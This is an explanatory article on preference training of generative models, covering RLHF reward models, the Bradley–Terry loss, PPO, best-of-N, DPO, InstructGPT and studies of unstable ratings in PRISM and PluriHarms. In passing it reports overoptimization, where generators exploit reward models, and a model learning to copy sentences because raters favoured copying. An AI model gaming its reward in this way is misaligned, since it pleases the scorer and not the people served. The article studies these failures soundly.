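# Training generative models on many people's ratings: how preference feedback works and where it fails

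## What preference training is and what it assumes

Preference training fine-tunes a generative model on people's judgments of its outputs. Chatbot developers use it after a model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers of image, video and music generators also use versions of it. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In a simple example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on chatbot answers, the prompt asks whether the chatbot knows who the South African president is. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and that it is worth checking a current source. The rater preferred the second answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) use this pair as the running example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians.

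Suppose a developer shows the same pair to five people, and four of them pick the Ramaphosa answer. Each pick is a comparison, meaning one rater's choice of the better of two outputs for the same prompt. The raters need not explain whether accuracy, length or the polite caveat decided it. The developer pools their picks with many thousands of others, on other prompts, and uses them to fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that raters would be more likely to choose. Then the generator (the model under training, which many papers call the "policy") writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. If raters favour full sentences and a caveat on most prompts, the generator will produce more of both on prompts that no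 rater saw, including prompts unrelated to South African politics.

### Why ratings

Nobody can write a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone. The same difficulty arises outside language. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A programmer would have to define success as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough version of that function often produces behaviour that scores well but is not what anyone wanted. But a person watching the robot can tell fairly easily which of two attempts went better.

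Training on good examples is the obvious alternative, and developers do that first, but it has limits. Writing the examples is slow and expensive, and there is no single correct answer for tone or creativity. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that a model trained to reproduce human text gets no signal that inventing a fact is worse than choosing the wrong synonym. A rater comparing two summaries supplies that signal. Nathan Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also emphasises that judging is easier than writing, because people who could not produce a good answer can often recognise one.

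Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, which is a reason to ask for a choice between two outputs instead of a mark out of ten. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports the same trouble with scores in early trials, and its tests on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons lost little information.

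### Where the method came from

Learning from human ratings predates all of these papers, but Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, made it work with deep neural networks. Their raters watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and picked the better clip. With 700 such choices per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true scoring rule. The Atari results, with 5,500 choices per game, were more mixed. The researchers also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no scoring rule to compare with, from 900 comparisons that took them less than an hour.

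Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language. They started from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and paid raters to choose the best of four continuations of a passage from a book. About 5,000 choices were enough to shift the model's style, and raters then preferred the tuned version to the original at least 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summarizing articles, where the model mostly copied whole sentences even after 60,000 ratings.

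A year later Stiennon and colleagues returned to summaries with larger models and 64,832 comparisons, and supervised the raters much more closely. In one example, a young man asks Reddit for advice about a first date at the beach. The preference-trained model's summary mentioned that this was his first date ever and that he was nervous, details that the model trained only on human-written summaries left out. Across the test set, raters preferred the preference-trained model's summaries to those by the original posters 61% of the time, against 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times its size. Some of the improvement came from the tuned models writing longer summaries, but raters still preferred the largest model's summaries about 65% of the time after a correction for length. OpenAI soon applied the same method to general instructions in InstructGPT.

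### What human preference does in 2026

In 2017, developers chose between a hand-written scoring rule and human ratings. They now have more options, and the laboratories' 2026 documents describe combining them.

Automatic checks are the most reliable. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or run a piece of code against tests. Developers call the resulting scores verifiable rewards. For tasks with no single right answer, developers can use a rubric, a written list of criteria that an AI judge applies one by one. The results are then combined into a single score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) cautions that everything then depends on the quality of the judge. A developer can also skip the rubric and have an AI model compare outputs in place of a human rater, as in Constitutional AI, where a written set of principles guides the AI's feedback.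 Reward models built on preferences still apply to the widest range of tasks, according to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), but they need a supply of ratings and it can be hard to tell what they are rewarding.

Developers usually use automatic checks to train models on mathematics, code and logic, and use preferences and rubrics for the rest. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a typical recipe from NVIDIA. The first and main stage of reinforcement learning uses verifiable rewards, the second covers software engineering, and the third uses RLHF to improve instruction-following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a similar split, in which checkers handle logic and code, an AI judge compares other answers with a fixed reference answer, and a second judge marks research reports against a rubric.

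Most human ratings now enter through that comparing judge, at least in the open recipes. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the judge is a large language model that NVIDIA trained using its HelpSteer3 method and dataset of human preference annotations. It reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers and then scores both. The prompts come partly from HelpSteer3 and partly from Arena, a public website where visitors vote between chatbots. People's ratings thus shape the judge, which then rates the generator's output in their place during training. NVIDIA still collects new ratings. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), published in October, it trained a model specifically for chat quality, mainly by RLHF and with newly collected preference data, while also averaging scores across rubrics.

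The Chinese company DeepSeek has moved further from the original method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping conventional reward models. The generator also acts as the judge, guided by rubrics, and training improves both its judging and its answering. DeepSeek still kept what it calls "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". In *GLM-5* (2026), the report on another open model, people contribute differently, by writing expert answers that serve as examples of style.

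There is much less information about the closed models. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks but gives no quantities or method. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure under European Union rules, confirms that fine-tuning data for the Gemini 3 Pro family included human-preference data. Google also sells the technique to customers, and Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* recommends it for subjective preferences that are hard to define with labels. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists user interactions, synthetic data and work by experienced professionals, but does not mention preference ratings. The European form has no question about ratings, so the omission is weak evidence that OpenAI did not use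 them. For the earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI refers to information that users, human trainers and researchers "provide or generate", which could well include ratings.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) goes further, stating that most providers depend heavily on RLHF, though it criticises how little they disclose. Lambert is more cautious and says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Cost gives developers a reason to use fewer human raters. Lambert describes a contract of around $500,000, with ratings delivered in weekly batches over six weeks, as a small one. On this evidence, developers still use human preferences in training in 2026, mainly for tone, helpfulness and open-ended tasks, and often indirectly, through an AI judge. Outsiders cannot tell how much the leading closed models rely on them.

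### The eight assumptions

The case for preference training is that training a generator on people's ratings makes it serve people better. That argument depends on roughly the following assumptions.

1. A rating records a preference that the rater actually holds.
2. Rating errors are random, so they cancel out when there are enough ratings.
3. The raters resemble the people who will use the outputs.
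4. A single score can combine the preferences of people who want different things.
5. Raising the predicted score raises what people really prefer.
6. What people approve of when they rate is accurate and good for them.
7. People can judge outputs one at a time, without regard to what else the generator produces.
8. Raters answer sincerely and do not use their ratings to steer the result.

Some of these assumptions appear in the founding papers. Christiano and colleagues state their formal goal as a conditional: if a reward function generates the person's preferences, the trained system should earn a high reward by that function. The "if" clause contains the first assumption and, when there is more than one rater, the fourth. Stiennon and colleagues avoided part of the problem by defining a good summary as one the researchers themselves judged good, then training the raters to agree with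 them. That is sensible for an experiment, but a chatbot for the general public has no such small group to decide what counts as good, so the third and fourth assumptions matter much more there.

Raters usually prefer the tuned generator to the starting model, meaning the same generator before preference training, but this preference isn't enough to confirm all of these assumptions. Ziegler and colleagues warned against reading too much into it when the same pool of raters supplied the training data. In that case, the preference shows that training fitted those raters' judgments. Showing that the judgments capture what people care about takes evidence from outside the ratings.

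### Noise, bias and disagreement

Ratings of the same pair often conflict, and they can do so for quite different reasons.

Noise is random rating error, such as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button or misreads a clip. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, however obvious the better clip is.

Bias is rating error in a consistent direction. The copied summaries in the GPT-2 experiment are a likely example. Ziegler and colleagues told their raters to penalise inaccuracy but said nothing about copying, and some raters seem to have checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. The raters therefore favoured copied summaries, and the generator learned to copy.

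Disagreement is a sincere difference between raters, with no error on either side. If one reader wants a summary to be as short as possible and another wants every important detail, they will choose differently between the same two summaries.

The difference matters because collecting more ratings helps with only one of the three. If eleven raters each pick the better answer 70% of the time, independently of one another, their errors are noise and the majority will be right about 92% of the time. With a hundred raters, the majority would almost never be wrong. But if a shared bias leads each rater to pick the worse answer 70% of the time, the same arithmetic makes the majority of eleven wrong about 92% of the time, and adding raters makes a wrong majority more likely. If instead 70% of people sincerely want the short answer and 30% want the long one, a bigger sample gives a more precise estimate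 of that split but doesn't remove it.

Agreement rates, the figure that papers most often report about their raters, do not distinguish noise, disagreement and bias. In the GPT-2 experiment, the researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way choices, where guessing would give 25%. In the later summary experiment, the researchers agreed on 73% of two-way choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Either shortfall from full agreement could be noise, disagreement or both. Showing the same rater the same pair twice would help, since raters with settled tastes do not contradict themselves as careless raters do. Bias is harder to find this way, because raters who share a bias agree with each other and with themselves. Finding it takes a standard other than the ratings, such as a fact-check of the summary against the article.

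## From ratings to a tuned generator

Some forms of preference training fit the reward model and tune the generator in separate steps, and others merge the two. Nearly all use the same model of how people choose.

### Forms of feedback

Developers most often ask raters for comparisons. A comparison records which output the rater preferred but not by how much, so a rater who finds one answer slightly clearer produces the same data as one who finds the other answer dangerous. It also doesn't record whether either output was good, and Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only the less incorrect of the two. Some interfaces also have raters mark how strong their preference is, on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Anthropic's early chatbot work used an eight-step scale, then reduced each rating to a plain choice before training the reward model.

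A rater can also rank several outputs at once. Ranking K outputs yields K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so 4 outputs give 6 and 9 outputs give 36. This is quicker than asking about each pair separately, but the comparisons are not independent evidence. If the rater misreads one of nine outputs, the mistake can affect all eight comparisons that include it.

Scores such as 1 to 7 are quick to give, but raters use the scale differently and high scores bunch together. Scores seem to carry more information than comparisons because they record how good an output is, not just which one won. However, *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) shows that when raters each have their own unknown cut-offs between grades, putting items in a fine-grained order takes far more scores than comparisons. A thumbs up or down is a two-point scale with the same weakness. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*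 (2026) notes that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different people.

Developers can combine scores and comparisons. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) treat a score as a comparison between the item and an imaginary item of middling quality, whose position the model learns from the data. In their simulations, mixing the two beat using either alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the comparisons concentrated on those items.

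The format also affects what people say they prefer. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people score chatbot answers one at a time from 1 to 7 and, separately, choose between pairs of the same answers, with "equal" as an option. Over 500 pairs, the choice implied by the scores differed from the direct choice 58% of the time. Choosing uniformly at random among the three options would give a mismatch 67% of the time. Ties probably explain some of the conflict, since two scores of 6 count as "equal" even if the rater slightly prefers one answer, and people saw the conflicting pairs as close in quality. But people also seemed to apply different standards in the two formats, giving denser answers higher scores in isolation and favouring accuracy when they saw two answers together.

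Which tuned system looked better depended on how people judged them. Bansal and colleagues built one system from an AI model's comparisons and another from its scores. When people judged by comparison, the comparison-based system beat the untuned model by 11.2 percentage points and the score-based system beat it by 5.3. When people judged by scores, the margins were 4 and 5 points, respectively.

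### The Bradley–Terry model and the reward model's loss

To turn comparisons into scores, the developer needs a rule that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It gives each output y for a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y), and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

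P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

The reward model is normally a language model with its last layer replaced. The original last layer predicts the next word, and the new one outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss, averaged over all comparisons:

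loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Logarithms here and below are natural. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that if only the last layer is adjustable, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two lists of features. For the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, each list has 12,288 entries.

Suppose an early version of the reward model gives 1.5 to the answer naming Ramaphosa as South Africa's president and 0.5 to the one naming Zuma. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater picks Ramaphosa is 0.73. If the rater does, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater picks Zuma, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. The size of the correction equals the predicted probability of the answer the rater did not pick. If the rater picks Ramaphosa, an update with a step size of 1, applied directly to the scores, would raise the first score by 0.27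 and lower the second by 0.27. The predicted chance would then be 0.82 and the loss 0.19.

When five raters split four to one, the average loss is lowest at a predicted chance of 0.8, which requires a score difference of log 4, or about 1.39. A difference of 4 would make the model much too confident, and the one dissenting pick would raise the average loss from 0.50 to 0.82. So the score difference reflects how consistently people choose one answer, which may have little to do with how much better they think it is. The fitted difference is also the same whether the fifth rater made a mistake or really preferred the short answer.

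The formula has three consequences. First, adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary and comparisons alone cannot show that an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another. Second, if all the raters agree, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, and only limits on training stop the gap from growing indefinitely. Third, the model requires preferences to be consistent across pairs: if 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, it implies that 88% prefer A to C. No set of scores can reproduce preferences that run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, but Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in their survey of preference training, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that real choices sometimes form such circles.

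### Reward minus a penalty for drift

With a reward model in hand, the developer could simply tune the generator for the highest average score. The trouble is that the reward model saw ratings only of certain kinds of output, and its scores become unreliable elsewhere. A generator that chases the score without restraint would also collapse onto one top-scoring answer per prompt. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

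average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π(y | x) is the tuned generator's probability of producing output y for prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the starting model's. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over outputs from the tuned generator. It is zero when the two models match, and grows when the tuned generator often produces outputs that the starting model would rarely produce. β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

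This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The solution multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor that grows with the output's reward, then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. This solution is optimal because the objective for any generator equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between that generator and the solution. The first term is the same for every generator, and the second reaches its minimum of zero only when the generator and the solution are identical.

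Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, A, B and C, with starting probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, multiplying each starting probability by e^(reward/β) gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.60, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74. Dividing by their sum, 2.15, gives the new probabilities, 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. C has the highest reward, but B is now the most likely because it started three times as likely as C.

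| | A | B | C | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.98 | 2.18 |

At β = 1, the solution has an average reward of 1.06 and a penalty of 0.30, for a total of about 0.77. The unchanged generator scores 0.50. Always producing C would give an average reward of 2 but a penalty of 2.30, for a total of −0.30. With a smaller β, the penalty matters less, and the generator moves almost all of its probability to C.

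Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward lead of one point means raters choose the higher-reward output at odds of 2.72 to 1. At β = 1, tuning multiplies the starting odds between two outputs by the raters' odds. At β = 0.5 it multiplies them by the square of the raters' odds, and at β = 0.2 by the fifth power. So a small β can turn a mild majority preference into near-certainty. An output with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward, because the formula only reweights what the starting model could already produce.

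For real text, nobody can compute the solution directly, because Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens, so developers use one of several approximations.

### PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, works by trial and error. One round runs roughly as follows.

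1. The generator writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the algorithm subtracts β times the log of the ratio between the tuned and starting probabilities, token by token.
3. A further network, the value model, estimates what score to expect from each point in the answer.
4. The algorithm makes tokens more probable where the result beat that estimate, and less probable where it fell short.
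5. A limit known as clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction in one round. InstructGPT's limit was 20%.

The next round uses fresh answers from the updated generator. PPO's main strength is that the reward model can score these answers even when they are of a new kind or respond to prompts that no rater has seen. PPO also takes a lot of compute, because a typical setup keeps four models running (the generator, the starting model, the reward model and the value model), and it needs careful adjustment to stay stable.

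### Best-of-N

Best-of-N leaves the generator unchanged. For each prompt, the generator writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. In the example with three outputs, best-of-4 would return A only if all four draws were A, which has probability 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13. It would return B with probability 0.53 and C with probability 0.34. Only the order of the rewards matters, so raising C's reward from 2 to 200 would change nothing. In the exact solution above, the same increase would make C almost certain.

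Choosing the best of N moves the distribution of outputs, and a short calculation shows how far. Rank every possible answer by reward and let u be the share of the starting model's answers that score below a given one. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, values near u become N × uᴺ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the best-of-N answers gives

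KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The divergence is 0.64 for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16, and 3.86 for N = 128. It grows slowly, while the compute required grows in proportion to N.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that the formula is only an upper bound. Many papers treat it as exact, including *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). The formula assumes that no two draws are the same. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, but the formula's value grows without limit as N increases. In the three-output example with N = 4, the true value is 0.52, while the formula gives 0.64. The formula is close for long answers, where repeats are very unlikely. Beirami and colleagues also showed that, as judged by the reward model itself, the best of N can beat a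 single draw from the starting model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 80% for N = 4.

Best-of-N is easy to build and often gives a good trade-off between reward and drift, so researchers use it as a standard of comparison. Developers can also use it for training by fine-tuning the generator on the winning answers, as Meta did for Llama 2. But the same KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation in best-of-N and reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-N both to improve real quality and to damage it.

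### DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the exact solution and rearranged it to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

This says that a generator tuned to its optimum reveals the reward it was tuned for. An output whose probability has risen a lot must have had a high reward. The obstacle is Z(x), which nobody can compute. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

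loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen | x) / π₀(chosen | x)) − β log(π(rejected | x) / π₀(rejected | x)))

Every quantity in it is a probability that the generator or the starting model assigns to a given text, so the developer can train the generator directly on the stored comparisons, much as one trains a classifier.

The three-output example confirms the algebra. At β = 1, the logs of the ratios between tuned and starting probabilities are −0.77 for A, 0.23 for B and 1.23 for C. These are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2, each reduced by log Z (0.77), so the differences between them are unchanged.

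When training begins, the generator is identical to the starting model, so both log ratios are zero, the predicted chance of the rater's choice is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Each update raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. The update is larger for pairs that the generator puts in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the generator could produce degenerate text.

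Like the two-stage method, DPO needs comparisons and a starting model, relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, and aims for the KL-penalised optimum. With unlimited data covering every kind of answer, and perfect optimisation, the two methods would produce the same model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO can also over-optimise, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit.

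In practice, the two methods differ mainly in what they learn from. PPO generates new answers throughout training and receives a score for each. Basic DPO trains only on the answers in its dataset, so it gets no feedback on new mistakes the tuned generator starts to make. DPO also applies the KL penalty less directly. PPO measures drift on the generator's current outputs and penalizes it at every step, while DPO includes the penalty only through the formula for the optimum, which an unfinished training run may not match. Because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios, it can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer loses probability faster. The lost probability goes to other answers, possibly ones that no rater compared.

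Early results favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues compared methods on Reddit summaries, using GPT-4 as the judge. DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's beat them 57% of the time. When people compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. The models had up to 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the PPO result depends on how well the researchers tuned it. Raheja and Pochhi cite later work in which PPO did better when the comparisons lacked variety. They also describe a compromise, iterative DPO, which alternates between collecting preferences on the current generator's answers and using DPO to train on those preferences.

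### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-documented early example of the full method applied to general instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was made. The researchers began with GPT-3, which could continue a text fluently but often ignored what the user had asked for. They hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and worked in three stages.

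In the first stage, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 training prompts, most of which they had also written, and GPT-3 learned to imitate the answers. In the second stage, raters ranked between 4 and 9 model answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, most of which came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on the resulting pairs, leaving out ties. At first it overfitted badly, because each answer appeared in up to eight pairs and the model trained on it that many times in a single pass through the shuffled pairs. The researchers fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. Because the zero point of the scores was arbitrary, they also shifted the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

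The third stage used PPO on about 31,000 customer prompts, with no further human ratings. The researchers set β to 0.02. In the exact solution at that β, a one-point lead in reward would multiply the odds of one answer over another by exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹, so the penalty and the length of training must both have limited the drift. PPO made the model worse at some standard tests of reading and translation. Raising β did not fully repair this and greatly reduced the reward. Mixing in updates on GPT-3's original training text worked better, though the model still did worse on some tests.

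Raters who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group that had not been screened in the same way agreed 77.3% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some raters and tested them on others, the models predicted 69.6% of the new raters' choices, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had trained on. These results are hard to judge because the highest possible accuracy depends on how disagreement is spread across pairs. If raters were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, 73% agreement would limit any model to about 73% accuracy. If every pair split 84 to 16, agreement would also be about 73%, but a perfect model could be right 84% of the time. Collecting several ratings of each pair would help distinguish these cases, but for cost reasons most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one rater.

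Raters preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the tuned model, InstructGPT, to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. Raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. On tasks such as summarizing a text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

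The comparison across sizes is impressive, but it reflects the combined effect of all three training stages, because GPT-3 had no training in following instructions. Imitating the contractors' answers had already produced a large improvement, and PPO added to it. The test prompts also came mainly from customers of earlier InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, though the results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

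Some of the instructions given to raters seem to have influenced the model's behaviour. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the reward model had learned to favour hedging because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility.

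Recent pipelines still start with imitation and follow it with optimisation, but change most of the parts. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for training on automatic checks, does without PPO's value model. It generates several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the others'. *PaperGym* (2026) applies GRPO to models that write research plans. The model first learns to match the word-by-word probabilities it would give if it could see the marking rubric, and GRPO then uses the rubric score as the reward. *G3PO* (2026) combines verifiable rewards with preferences, and reports an average of 48.1%, compared with 45.4% for GRPO, on a medical test that an AI model marked against a rubric.

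Developers have also changed how they collect ratings. InstructGPT's comparisons came mostly from models trained only through the imitation stage, so its reward model was trained on relatively few answers of the kind that PPO later produced. Lambert reports that developers now try to collect ratings on outputs from the current family of models, and that Llama 2's data collection had 14 stages.

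## Whether a rating records a real preference

The Bradley–Terry model treats every recorded choice as evidence of how much people like an output. But when an interface requires raters to choose A or B, even those who don't care which is better will choose one. Survey researchers ran into this problem long before chatbots existed.

### Answers without opinions

In 1956, 1958 and 1960, an American election survey asked the same people the same policy questions. The political scientist Philip Converse found that answers given two years apart correlated only weakly, at about 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 would mean that nobody's position had shifted. Gradual changes of mind could not explain this, because the overall split of opinion had hardly moved and answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. According to *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), Converse proposed a "black-and-white"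 model in which some people held a fixed opinion and the rest gave random answers, called non-attitudes. On one question, about power and housing, the model predicted the later correlation almost perfectly.

Other political scientists reanalysed the same data and blamed the questions, which they thought were too imprecise to capture people's steady views. Smith thinks opinions range from firm to absent, with no clear line between them. The review also describes a 1978 experiment in which Americans placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. When the question did not mention "don't know", 4.7% of people gave that answer, compared with 22.4% when it was an explicit option. A comparison that doesn't let raters choose a tie resembles the question that did not mention "don't know".

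Psychologists have found that people's stated preferences can also change with the form of the question. *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic's 1995 review, describes an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers chose between two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. One bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and the other had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. Of the people who chose the first bet, 87% put a higher price on the second, probably because people attend mainly to the odds when they choose and to the size of the prize when they set a price. On this view, people often build a preference while answering, and the form of the question affects the result. The mismatch that Bansal and colleagues found between people's scores for chatbot answers and their direct choices looks like a similar effect.

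### Four things a rating may be

In *Position*, a machine-learning conference paper, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to preference training. They sort ratings into non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artefacts and genuine preferences. Most of their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers out of 100, and which includes the question about the South African president.

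A non-attitude is a rating with no preference behind it. One PRISM rater saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the user's "Hello" on three occasions, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. To detect non-attitudes, the developer shows the rater the same item again, after enough other items to make the first score hard to remember.

A rater with a constructed preference has reasons, but how they weigh them depends on what comes to mind at the time. A chatbot asked whether Kanye West is a good role model replied that it had no strong opinion. One rater gave this reply 87 one time and 54 another. It could deserve a high score for being balanced or a low one for being evasive. Rewording is the main test for constructed preferences, because a settled view should stay the same when the phrasing changes without changing the meaning.

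A measurement artefact comes from the way the task is set up or carried out. In one case, a chatbot repeated the user's question, and the same rater scored this response 47 one time and 1 another. The 47 suggests that the rater had not read the answer. Some raters may also habitually click whichever answer comes first, which developers can detect by reversing the order. Artefacts are harder to find when raters understand the instructions differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every test of repetition, rewording and order, because each applies the same meaning throughout. To find this problem, developers have to ask raters what they think the word means, or test statistically whether different groups interpret the same items differently.

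A rater who really prefers the answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa should choose it again next week, with the answers in the opposite order and the question reworded. That preference should also help predict what the rater does outside the rating task.

### Repeated and reworded questions

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same rater gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. These numbers don't show how common each kind is among ratings in general, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent cases. The classification also depends on their judgment of what a person could plausibly care about. They classed all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes,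 but they did not require the earlier conversation to match. One rater gave 100 and then 50 to the same polite reply to a thank-you for investment advice, and the quality of the advice may have differed.

How often PRISM raters contradicted themselves is unclear. In the paper's main table, 136 of 683 pairs of similar items scored by the same person (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart, and fewer than half of those 136 pairs had identical answers. The same table gives the typical rater a conflict rate of 56%, and an appendix reports 55% across 43,933 pairs. The larger pool may well include different answers to the same prompt, which a careful rater should score differently, so the higher rates are weak evidence of instability.

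The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains 100 people's ratings of the harm in 150 prompts, many of them deliberately borderline, from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum harm). Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked at seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged that three of the pairs made the same request in different words. For these pairs, a rater's two scores differed by 15 points or less 71% of the time, and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. Raters scored the first request 15 points higher on average, so the two may be less equivalent than the one researcher who compared them thought.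 In the other four pairs, one prompt was supposed to be clearly worse, and raters scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher only 8% of the time.

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent raters change the pooled verdict. For each rater, they measured how much scores varied among prompts on the same theme, such as child harm or privacy, and divided this by the variation in random sets of that rater's scores. Raters with lower ratios judged the prompts more harmful, by 13 points on average. They also repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as harmful. They report that removing the inconsistent raters flips the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. However, in an appendix they report that 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) flipped when they kept only the more consistent half of raters, and another 11 flipped when they kept only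 the less consistent half. These add up to 28, or 18.7%, which may be how the 18.6% figure arose.

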